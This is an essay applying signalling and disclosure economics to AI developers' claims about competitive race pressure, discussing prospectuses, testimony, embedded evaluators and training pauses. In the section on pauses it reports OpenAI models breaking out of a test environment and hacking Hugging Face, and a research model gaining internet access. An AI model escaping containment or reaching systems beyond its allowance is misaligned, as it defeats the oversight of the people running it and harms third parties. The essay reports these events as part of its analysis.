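Suppose a developer's market position is either strong or weak, and it wants investors to think it strong and the competition authority to think it weak. In private, it would tell investors it was strong and the authority it was weak whatever the truth, so neither could believe it. Now suppose it must make one public statement to both. In this invented example, convincing investors that it is strong is worth 10 to the company if that is true, but only 3 if it isn't, because the share price will fall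 when the truth comes out. Looking strong to the authority costs it 6 either way. A strong company therefore gains 4 by saying it is strong, while a weak one would lose 3 and so admits that it is weak. Both audiences can believe the public statement, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline.

Opposing incentives from different audiences keep a company honest only if a false claim of strength gains it less with at least one audience than a true claim would. If convincing investors were worth 10 even to a weak company, weak and strong companies alike would claim to be strong, and the statement would convey nothing. A false claim may gain as much as a true one for a developer that is about to sell shares and spend the money quickly.

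A second audience can also ruin a conversation that would have been honest in private, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. A developer might be willing to tell a security official that it has lost its lead, but not while its investors are listening. A regulator who insists on public testimony could then learn less than one who asks in private. Sometimes the sender does best by telling neither audience anything. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who keeps two candidates for one promotion from leaving by not revealing who will get it. Developers may have similar reasons to be vague about how far ahead they are.

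For one audience to keep a company honest with another, both must also be hearing about the same thing. Anthropic's $30 trillion market estimate and its warnings about Chinese developers are different claims, so investors who like the first give the company little reason to be accurate about the second.

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov tested the idea in a laboratory. Senders conveyed more in games where theory allows honesty than in games where it allows only uninformative messages, and adding another audience clearly changed communication between the sender and the original receiver. So the effect isn't confined to theory, although these games were much simpler than a stock market filing.

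### Asking several experts

A regulator who doubts one developer might ask another, but whether this helps depends on what the second one wants. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) analyzes a decision maker who consults two experts in turn. Consulting both is never better than consulting one if they are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if their biases are opposed. In the opposed case, a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal can lead the experts to reveal everything they know.

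If two developers both want the regulator to overestimate race pressure, the second has little reason to correct the first one's exaggeration, but an expert who wants the regulator to underestimate that pressure has a strong reason to correct it. On chip exports, then, an official should learn more from hearing Nvidia answer Anthropic than from hearing a second company that would also gain from tighter controls.

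But in this model every expert knows the same thing, while real developers each know things the others don't. A second developer with the same bias can therefore still add information, though less than one might think from counting the companies that agree.

It also matters whether the regulator has more than one question. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that when a problem has several dimensions and there is more than one expert, full honesty is generally possible however large the conflicts of interest are. The regulator asks each expert about the part of the problem where it has nothing to gain by misleading her. Suppose a cloud company wants officials to overestimate the demand for chips but doesn't care what they think of Chinese models, while a model developer cares what they think of Chinese models but not of chip demand. She can ask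 the model developer about chips and the cloud company about the models. In practice, companies would seldom have such separate interests or know so much about each other's business.

Sobel describes a result by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which even a single expert can credibly report that one quantity is larger than another, although the expert couldn't credibly report the size of either. A developer that wants all its rivals to look threatening may still be honest about which of them threatens it most, but only if it wants to exaggerate the threat from each to about the same degree. A developer lobbying for export controls wouldn't meet this condition when comparing Google and DeepSeek, because it would have a particular reason to name DeepSeek.

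### Saying it again and again

Developers talk to the same officials for years, and a lie now could make those officials trust them less later. In the simplest models of reputation, the receiver doesn't know whether an adviser shares her interests or opposes them, but she finds out after each round whether the advice was true. An adviser who opposes her then has a reason to tell the truth for a while, because it makes her more likely to believe a later lie about a bigger decision.

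Suppose a developer has been right about chip supplies for three years and now says that China is months from a decisive breakthrough. Its record is some evidence that it is well informed, but weaker evidence that it is being honest about the new claim, particularly if it is also asking for far more money than was ever at stake before.

Concern for reputation can also lead an honest developer to play down the pressure it is under. It may want the regulator to know about the pressure, but worry about sounding like a company lobbying against rules and losing trust it expects to need later. This can happen even if the regulator eventually learns that the pressure was real, because self-interested developers claim to be under pressure more often, whether or not they are.

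However, a lasting relationship can produce better results. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies the Sobel and Crawford game when very patient players repeat it and can renegotiate their arrangement if both would gain. In the efficient outcomes that survive renegotiation, the sender tells the truth and the receiver concedes at most half the bias. In the running example, a developer would truthfully report pressure of 40, and in return the regulator would knowingly act as if it were at most 45.

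Such a bargain may not often be possible in AI policy, because officials change jobs and administrations change policy. One decision about chips or subsidies can also be worth more to a developer than everything it might later gain from being trusted.

### Where AI developers don't fit the model

The least realistic assumption is that the regulator knows the developer's bias. In the worked example, she can interpret "high" because she knows that the developer wants 10 extra points. In reality she would have to guess the bias, and her interpretation would depend heavily on that guess.

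Suppose she assumes a bias of 10, so she estimates the pressure at 15 when the developer says "low" and 65 when it says "high". The developer says "low" only when the estimate it wants her to have is below 40, halfway between the two. If its bias is really 30, it says "low" only when the pressure is under 10. "High" then covers everything from 10 to 100, with an average of 55, so her estimate of 65 is 10 points too high on average. If the bias is 40 or more, the developer always says "high", and her estimate should have stayed at 50. If the developer has no bias, "high" means an average of 70, so her estimate is 5 points too low on average. The right estimate after hearing "high" therefore depends on the developer's bias, which she can't observe.

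The bias can also differ between a company's founders and its sales team, and it can change quickly, for example when the company starts preparing to sell shares.

Some statements remain credible despite this. Blume and colleagues describe a model by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken in which the receiver is unsure of the sender's bias. In that model, a sender whose interests match the receiver's can reveal the exact truth if it is low enough. A developer that could gain from exaggerating wouldn't say its race pressure is only 8, so the regulator can take that statement almost literally, but not a claim of 92.

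In the model, the sender sees the state perfectly, but developers don't know everything they talk about. A developer knows how it reacts to competition, but it may know little more than an outside analyst about an unreleased Chinese AI model. Correcting for the developer's bias doesn't fill gaps in its knowledge, so an official should expect to learn less from its claims about rivals than from its claims about itself.

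Some false statements carry a risk for the speaker. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to a lawsuit, and some claims can be checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies cases between pure cheap talk and statements that can't be false. Most race claims reach the public through interviews and blog posts, which are closer to cheap talk.

### How people treat biased advice in experiments

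Real receivers often fail to discount biased statements by the right amount, though in theory they do. Cai and Wang (2006) had people play the Crawford and Sobel game in a laboratory. The sender saw which of five numbers was the true one and sent a message to a receiver, who then chose an action. The experimenters varied the bias between games. As the theory predicts, less information got through when interests diverged more, and average payoffs were very close to those in the most informative outcome.

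*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports that senders in the laboratory revealed more of the truth than theory predicts, and that receivers relied on their messages more than theory predicts. These departures partly offset each other, since trusting a message too much does less harm when the message is more honest than it needs to be. The same trust is dangerous when the sender isn't unusually honest. A company's statement to a regulator may have passed through lawyers and lobbyists, who have had more time to think about strategy than a laboratory volunteer.

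In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) had people in Taiwan play both a five-state game and a simplified three-state version. Messages again revealed more than theory predicts, though behavior in the simpler game was closer to the prediction. Some of the excess honesty may therefore come from people failing to work out how best to mislead, rather than from a dislike of lying. If so, experienced lobbyists should show less excess honesty.

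Competition between senders can make communication worse. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two senders with private biases send messages to one receiver at the same time. The senders consistently exaggerated, and did so more over time until communication broke down. This resembles AI policy more closely than the single-sender games do, because officials hear from several companies at once and don't know exactly what each of them wants. Consulting opposing experts may therefore help much less than Krishna and Morgan's result suggests when the experts' biases are hidden.

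Not all receivers trust too much. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites some human experiments in which receivers were too credulous and others in which they gave messages too little weight because they were generally distrustful or disliked risk. An official therefore can't assume she knows whether she trusts too much or too little.

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't always reduce the bias it causes. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar. The estimators saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, while their advisers could study it up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when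 their incentive was secret, and about $24 when the estimators knew about it.

Disclosure made the advice *more* biased. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt morally free to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, and that they exaggerated further because they expected the estimators to discount what they said. Estimators generally didn't discount the advice enough, even when they knew about the conflict. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, a follow-up by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), examined both explanations and found that each could make advice more biased.

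Later evidence on disclosure is mixed. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) report that laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results, and that feedback, sanctions and social norms might reduce disclosure's harmful effects outside the laboratory. But they also argue that in the experiments with encouraging results, it is often unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A developer's executives may sincerely believe that the race leaves them no choice. An official who reads about their financial interests and then finds them sincere could easily discount their claims too little.

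## Statements that can be checked or punished, and silence

A *verifiable disclosure* is a statement whose truth the receiver can check, so the sender can only choose what to reveal and what to leave out. Such disclosures can inform a regulator even when talk alone can't, as when a developer always wants her to believe the highest possible figure. If the developer can prove its figure, she may learn the truth even when it shows her nothing. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that the receiver can learn almost everything from what the sender reveals and leaves out.

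### How silence becomes bad news

Suppose a developer wants the regulator to think it is losing customers to rivals. Its sales records show what share of its customers left last year. The regulator thinks 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40% are equally likely. The developer can show her the records or withhold them, but it can't forge them.

If developers never showed their records, she would estimate 20%, the average. A developer that had lost 30% or 40% would therefore gain by showing its records. Once she expects this, she knows that a silent developer lost at most 20%, and her estimate for a silent developer falls to 10%. A developer that lost 20% then gains by showing its records too. That lowers her estimate to 5%, so a developer that lost 10% also shows its records. Only a developer that lost nobody gains nothing by doing so, and she concludes that a silent developer lost nobody.

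Economists call this *unraveling*. If it always worked, regulators would hardly need disclosure rules, because they could assume the worst about anything a company could prove but didn't. But it often fails, for reasons that are common in AI.

The regulator may not know whether the company has the evidence, a problem Ronald Dye analyzed in 1985. Suppose half of all developers never recorded how many customers left. A silent developer might then simply have no records, so her best estimate of the share of customers it lost is about 16% instead of zero. Developers that lost nobody, or only 10%, can stay silent and be mistaken for those without records. If only one developer in ten lacked records, her estimate would be about 7%, and a developer that lost 10% would disclose it. A rule requiring developers to keep such records would therefore help her even if it didn't require them to publish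 anything.

Proof can also help rivals. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia showed that a company will withhold even fairly good news if revealing it would hurt the company enough. Competitors might learn from the sales records which customers are unhappy. If the regulator takes silence to mean zero, a developer that lost 10% could raise her estimate by 10 points by disclosing its records. It will still stay silent if helping competitors would hurt it more than the higher estimate would help it. So a developer that doesn't publish how much computing power it used to train a model may be hiding either a weakness or a strength.

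It also isn't obvious which news about competition is bad. When a developer doesn't disclose its market share, an investor may assume the share is small, while a competition authority may assume it is large.

Even in a setting without these complications, people trust silence too much. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had pairs of people play a laboratory game. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or leave the message blank. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. In theory, only a sender with a 1 should send a blank. In practice, senders revealed high numbers and often withheld low ones, and receivers guessed too high when the message was blank. Senders predicted these guesses accurately on average. If receivers respond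 to a blank by guessing more than 2, a sender with a 2 earns more by hiding it.

Players behaved more as the theory predicts when receivers learned the true number after each round, but officials rarely get such feedback about what a company left out. They can compensate a little by asking directly whether a record exists and offering to keep it confidential. If the company still refuses, there are fewer innocent explanations for its refusal.

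Companies are sometimes silent for legal reasons. US securities rules restrict how a company can promote its shares while it prepares to list them. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced its stock market filing in a short notice that named the exchange, the ticker symbol and two banks, and contained nothing about the business. Given those rules, investors had no reason to read the omission as bad news.

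### What a false statement costs

Even if a receiver can't check a claim when she hears it, the speaker may pay later if it turns out to be false. This table ranks the places where a developer speaks in the United States, from the least risk to the most:

| Venue | What the speaker risks by lying about a fact |
|---|---|
| Interview or post | Usually embarrassment; a fraud case if the lie misleads investors, or a false-advertising case if it helps sell a product |
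| Lobbying submission | Up to five years in prison for knowingly lying to a federal agency about something that matters to its decision |
| Testimony to Congress | The same penalty if the hearing is part of a committee's investigation or review; perjury if the witness took an oath |
| Securities filing | Lawsuits from investors who lost money, and action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
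| Sworn evidence in court | Perjury, with up to five years in prison, after questioning by an opponent who may hold the company's internal documents |

The maximum prison term for lying to an agency is the same as for perjury, so the ranking depends mostly on who would catch the lie. Shareholders who have lost money have a reason to look for errors, as does the other side in a lawsuit, but nobody in particular has a reason to check a policy submission.

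Most race claims are legally safe in every venue because they are too vague. American courts call a boast *puffery* if no reasonable person would rely on it, and they don't punish it. "We have the best models" is usually puffery, and Jared Kaplan's remark about competitors "blazing ahead" is hardly more precise. A developer's claim that a named rival's model scored within two points of its own on a named test isn't puffery. A developer asked to restate its claim with a measure and a date may therefore refuse partly because it would lose some legal protection.

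Under a 1995 law, investors generally can't win a suit over a listed company's forecast if the company labeled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The law doesn't cover forecasts made in initial public offerings, although judges apply a similar, older rule that gives weight to specific warnings. Investors suing over a false statement of fact in an offering document also don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A developer's first prospectus should therefore be a little more reliable than its later annual reports, even when the wording is the same.

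The law on false statements to government covers only statements that the speaker knows to be false. A founder who repeats a rumor about a secret Chinese program, and believes it, commits no crime. Opinions carry even less legal risk. Tarun Chhabra told senators that chips were the most significant controllable factor in China's progress, a judgment that no prosecutor could prove false. Alexandr Wang's figure for Chinese spending sounded like a fact, but it would be hard to prosecute him over it without first establishing what it measured.

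The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, also protects companies from antitrust suits over their lobbying. In the first case, railroads had secretly run a publicity campaign against trucking companies through groups that looked independent. The Court held that antitrust law didn't apply to an attempt to influence legislation, even a deceptive one. So if a large developer exaggerated the threat from China to win a law that burdened its smaller rivals, those rivals probably couldn't sue it under antitrust law. The immunity doesn't excuse perjury or lying to an agency, and it doesn't cover shams, such as a baseless lawsuit filed only to tie up a competitor.

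In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that investors can't use the main antifraud rule against a company that simply left something out, but they can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what is missing from it. The law on offering documents also covers the omission of facts that the rules require. A reader can therefore infer more when such a fact is missing from a prospectus than when an executive doesn't mention it in an interview.

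Competition authorities outside the US also punish false statements. In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving it misleading information during its review of Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp. Facebook had said it couldn't reliably match users' accounts on the two services, but the Commission found that Facebook's staff already knew matching them was possible. Facebook had made a specific claim in a formal review. OpenAI took much less risk when it complained to European officials about entrenched giants, because it spoke in general terms at a meeting.

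An executive's statements in the same venue can also deserve more or less weight over time. In 2018 Elon Musk posted that he had secured the funding to take Tesla private. The SEC sued, and he and Tesla paid $20 million each to settle. A jury later cleared him in a shareholder suit. Even a specific post about a listed company's shares doesn't always end in liability, but the risk is real. Anthropic has now listed its shares, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Dario Amodei's comments to an interviewer about rivals can now move a public share price, so he has more reason than he had a year ago to get the facts right.

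### Competition language in annual reports

If penalties make statements more informative, the annual reports of listed companies should be a good place to learn about competition. American companies file theirs with the SEC on Form 10-K. Miihkinen's *Empirical evidence on the consequences of competition-related 10-K language* covers 25,039 observations from 1996 to 2009, each for one listed US company in one year. It counts how often words such as "competitor" and "compete" appear per 1,000 words, leaving out phrases such as "less competition". The average was 0.57 and the highest figure was almost 5.

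Investors seem to have used this language. When a company's report contained more of it, the share price responded more strongly to that year's profits and less to profits in the following years. Miihkinen interprets this to mean that talk of competition helped investors understand the company's present position but made its future look less certain.

The language then became less frequent and more alike across companies, and it no longer had a link with future profits. Miihkinen suggests that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 may have contributed. Congress passed the law after a series of accounting scandals, and it made companies and their directors more accountable for what they reported. If so, tougher rules made what companies wrote about competition more uniform, and so less useful. Annual reports were also getting longer, which could explain part of the decline in frequency. The measure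 is a rate per 1,000 words, so the same discussion of competitors would score lower in a longer report.

Miihkinen also found that larger companies used less competition language. They may have had more secrets to protect, or they may have faced weaker competition. A competition authority would want to know which, but couldn't tell from the word count.

Some companies name their competitors, which ought to be more informative than general talk about competition. Eisdorfer, Ozik and Sadka (2023), in *Competition Management in Corporate Filings*, examined 119,785 annual reports from 1995 to 2017. About 27,000 of them named competitors, nearly 109,000 times in all. The named company was on average $38 billion larger than the one naming it, and only 5.67% of the mentions were mutual. For example, Bsquare, a software company worth $61.3 million, listed General Electric, IBM and Microsoft as competitors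 in its report for 2017, but none of them listed Bsquare.

A company that names a competitor and isn't named back isn't necessarily exaggerating. A single Microsoft product line could be the most serious threat Bsquare faces, even if Bsquare is too small to matter much to Microsoft. Eisdorfer and colleagues found stronger evidence of exaggeration. The larger the companies on a list, the less their products resembled those of the company that listed them, and the size gap was wider where executives' pay depended more on the share price. Moving from a small gap to a very large one was associated with a rise of nearly 10% in the share price over the next 15 months, almost all of which reversed by the end of the third year. Assets, sales and income showed no unusual growth. The researchers tried to adjust for the fact that very large companies sell many different things, which makes them look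 unlike any small company. Their finding is about averages, so it can't show that Bsquare in particular was exaggerating.

The law punishes false statements, but choosing whom to call a competitor is mostly a matter of judgment, so these companies could pick flattering rivals. A developer that compares itself to Google may be doing the same thing. It is better evidence when the larger company names the smaller one as a competitor. Microsoft, then OpenAI's biggest backer, added OpenAI to the competitors listed in its annual report in 2024. But competition authorities were looking into their partnership at the time, which gave Microsoft a reason to describe OpenAI as a rival.

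### Why risk warnings all sound alike

Companies put most of their warnings about competition in a section called "risk factors". The section is long because companies fear being sued for leaving something out, while an unnecessary warning does them almost no harm. Lawyers also have good reasons to fill it with stock phrases. Wording that has already held up in another company's lawsuit is safer than new wording, and specific details might help competitors or turn out to be wrong.

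As a result, a warning may be true and still be nearly useless as evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of companies under fierce competition warn investors about it, and so do 95% of companies under little competition. The likelihood ratio is then 1.04, so the warning should barely change the reader's opinion of how much competition a company faces.

American courts have let lawsuits proceed when a company used stock phrases to warn that a harm might happen even though it already had. This gives companies a reason to report past events accurately, so a reader looking for information should start with what they say about those events.

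### The filings of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX

Mills reports that Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. Much of that length is conventional. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, finds the usual warnings about competition, regulation and the economy next to much stranger ones, and Mowshowitz describes such filings as mostly repetitious boilerplate with a few parts worth attention. Anthropic states on the cover, as issuers must, that no regulator has passed judgment on the document's accuracy and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

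The prospectus is consistent with the executives' public remarks about competition. But its warning to investors that Anthropic's success depends on having the best models adds little to Kaplan's remark about competitors, since almost any technology company would warn that it has to keep its products good.

Anthropic's account of its contracts is more informative. Mills reports that the company has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases, and that some of the agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. Missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others, while customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. A lie about signed agreements like these would be easy to prove in court. Falling behind would hurt a company with large fixed bills and customers who can leave, so the contracts make Anthropic's claims of pressure more believable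 than Kaplan's remark does. But they don't show that any rival is close, and Anthropic created some of the pressure itself by choosing to sign them.

The point about customers suggests that Anthropic hasn't locked them in. The company would want a competition authority to believe this, but it is unwelcome news for investors. Anthropic had to tell both audiences the same thing in a document that carries heavy penalties for false statements, which makes the claim more credible than a similar remark made to an official in private.

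Elsewhere the filing is vaguer than what Anthropic's chief executive says in public. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, while she quotes the prospectus as warning that AI "could pose" catastrophic or existential risks. Lawyers prefer "could" because no outcome can prove it wrong. Amodei's numbers are more useful to a forecaster, although nobody could sue him over them. Similarly, an estimate in an ordinary policy paper of how many months rivals are behind can be more useful than a legally careful warning that they might catch up.

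SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, also develops AI and went public in June 2026. It had filed financial information by the start of that month, according to WNYC's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*. A reader has to separate the warnings in its public prospectus about rival rockets and satellites from those about rival AI models before comparing them with Musk's posts. A count of competition words across the whole document would mix the two. Since the listing, Musk's posts also carry the kind of legal risk that his posts about Tesla did.

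OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing and hadn't decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Companies must publish such drafts at least 15 days before they start presenting the offering to investors (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*). Until OpenAI publishes the draft, its silence about the contents is no sign of bad news, because almost any company would keep them private at this stage.

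Among statements that carry legal risk, the best evidence so far of how OpenAI sees its rivals is courtroom testimony. In April 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google that Google had turned down OpenAI's request to use its search technology. OpenAI stood to gain if the judge made Google share its data, so Turley had a reason to stress the refusal, but he could hardly have invented it because lawyers had the companies' emails about the request. His testimony supports OpenAI's complaint about large, entrenched companies more strongly than the general statements it made to European officials later that year.

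## Telling costly signals from gestures

Developers also try to show what they believe through actions, such as delaying products, letting inspectors in or pausing training. A *costly signal* is an act or commitment that would be a greater burden on the sender if its claim were false than if it were true. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when receivers can trust such acts. His example was a job applicant who gets a degree to prove his ability. The degree can prove it even if he learned nothing, as long as less able people find degrees much harder to get.

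A signal separates honest senders from dishonest ones only if dishonest senders would lose more by sending it than they would gain from being believed, and honest senders would lose less than they would gain.

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it puts safety ahead of speed, and offers to delay its next model as proof. If the regulator believes the claim, lighter oversight will save the developer $100 million. Each month of delay costs a dishonest developer $50 million but an honest one only $20 million, because the honest one would have spent much of that time on testing anyway. A one-month delay wouldn't show which kind of developer it is, since both would still gain. A three-month delay would cost the honest developer $60 million and the dishonest one $150 million, so only the honest one would gain. The same is true of any delay between two and five months. Beyond five months,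 the delay would cost even the honest developer more than it would save.

A large cost doesn't by itself prove that a developer is honest. If honest and dishonest developers both lost $50 million for each month of delay, a regulator couldn't tell them apart by how long they waited. The more a developer gains from being believed, the more the signal must cost. If the developer is about to sell shares and being believed is worth $500 million, a dishonest developer losing $50 million a month would still be willing to wait nine months, so the regulator should give weight only to a delay of more than ten.

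### Kinds of cost

The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a government to show that it is serious about a threat. It can *sink costs* by spending money up front that it won't get back whatever happens next, for example on moving troops. Or it can *tie its hands* by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, in which case it suffers only if it backs down. In Fearon's 1997 model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely because they can't easily retreat.

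The Center for Security and Emerging Technology applied these ideas to AI in a 2023 brief and added two more types of cost. *Installment costs* are incurred over time, such as when a company agrees to continuing checks on how it uses its chips. *Reducible costs* are incurred up front but can be recovered later, such as when a developer invests in models whose workings are easier to understand. A reducible cost is a good signal only if an honest developer can recover more of it than a dishonest one.

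Most of what AI developers offer is tied hands, so its value as a signal depends on how hard the promises are to break. Anthropic, for example, replaced its central safety promise in February 2026. The best-studied promises are the voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House, starting in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public conduct against a detailed list of criteria. The mean score was 54%. On securing *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft, the mean was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

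These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company may protect its weights well but have good security reasons not to say how, so a score of 17% doesn't mean that companies did only a sixth of what they promised. But if outsiders can't tell whether a company kept its promise, the company loses very little by breaking it, which makes the promise a weak signal.

### Four questions to ask

A receiver can test any supposedly costly act with four questions:

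1. What did the developer give up, as far as it could tell at the time?
2. Who outside the company can verify that?
3. Could the developer reverse the act quietly?
4. Would a developer with the opposite belief have done the same?

The last question matters most because answering it requires estimating the likelihood ratio, and even a very expensive act can have a ratio of 1, which means it is not evidence either way. The receiver also has to specify which belief she is testing, since an act can be good evidence that a company cares about safety without being evidence that its rivals are close.

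### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. CSET's brief treats the delay as a costly signal that Anthropic wanted to avoid setting off a rush. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no commercial reason to favor Anthropic. Altman complained to her that the brief criticized OpenAI while praising Anthropic.

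The strength of a costly signal depends on the cost the sender expected. Anthropic's delay looks extremely expensive now because ChatGPT became the most popular AI product in the world, but in mid-2022 hardly anyone expected a chatbot to do so well. Even OpenAI, which launched ChatGPT as a research preview, was surprised by the response, so Anthropic may have thought it was giving up only a modest business.

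Outsiders also don't know whether the 2022 model was good enough to succeed, or whether Anthropic, then a small company, could have afforded the computing power to serve millions of users. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but he doesn't quantify these sacrifices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice.

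The delay does well on the third question, because Anthropic couldn't get those months back. On the fourth, a developer that cared only about winning would probably have released the model, unless it thought the product wasn't ready. So the delay is fairly good evidence that in 2022 Anthropic's leaders worried about speeding up a race. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, when the company has public shareholders and very large computing bills.

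### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Amodei's September 2026 essay proposed a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, those governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

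The company acted fairly quickly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic kept the right to redact what the team publishes.

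According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions targeted information that could speed up other developers. That is a plausible claim about competition, but readers can't check it. They do know that the evidence is missing, since METR had negotiated the right to disclose redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them.

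METR also published a disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that wanted only a friendly endorsement wouldn't have chosen an evaluator that was free to publish this.

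Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the arrangement is nearly worthless. METR is small, and Anthropic can end its access at any time. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research center with some of them. A bank supervisor, by contrast, has legal powers and doesn't need the bank's permission to stay. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they are weaker objections to the arrangement as a signal, which only has to be something a less sincere company would be reluctant to copy.

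Hosting six visitors costs a company of Anthropic's size almost no money, but Anthropic did give up some secrecy and some control over bad news. It also can't end the access quietly, since METR would presumably tell people. But Amodei made the commitment about six weeks before Anthropic filed to list its shares, when looking responsible was especially valuable. Other companies have also pledged to work with outside evaluators or auditors, under an agreement with the White House, so the promise no longer distinguishes Anthropic much. The redactions and the published disagreement are more informative than the promise. None of this is evidence about how close Anthropic's rivals are.

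Amodei's second essay, in November, proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and broader pacing of the most advanced models. The speed limit might require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Parekh reports that Anthropic already uses a 14-day version internally. The difference between 14 days and 60 or more roughly indicates how much delay Anthropic will accept without its rivals. This difference is consistent with the claim that slowing down alone puts a company at a disadvantage, but also with a company wanting credit for restraint while giving up little.

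### Pauses, published data and resignations

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It described the episode in *Managing frontier AI risk* that November. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that OpenAI had already paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

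The autumn pause, eleven days without frontier training, is weak evidence that OpenAI would accept a competitive disadvantage for the sake of safety. OpenAI could have used the chips for other work, and outsiders mostly have to rely on its account of what stopped. Even a developer that cared only about speed might stop to repair a leak, because another escape could bring lawsuits or a government order. The pause does count a little against the most extreme race claims. If OpenAI's managers had thought that losing eleven days could lose them the race, they would probably have tried to fix the problem while training continued.

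Developers can't take back internal data once they publish it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as conceding that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's own curve. A developer that wanted no shared limits would have had little reason to help its rivals measure it. But a developer with an impressive curve may enjoy showing it off, and outsiders can't check the numbers. Kaplan also notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, so the curves omit part of what a rival would most like to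 know.

When employees resign in protest, they pay the cost personally. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, though he expected refusing to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take the shares, but he didn't know that when he refused, and few people would accept such a loss for a belief they didn't hold.

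Most resignations are harder to interpret. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling its culture "broken". How much a departure costs depends on how many shares the person loses and what other offers they have. Even a costly departure shows only that the person is sincere, not that they are right. Robinson was in a good position to judge how OpenAI handles safety, but someone in his job wouldn't necessarily know how far behind Google or DeepSeek is.

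### When a costly act pays

A company can also gain from a cost it really bears. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a large firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs, if the measure hurts its competitors more.

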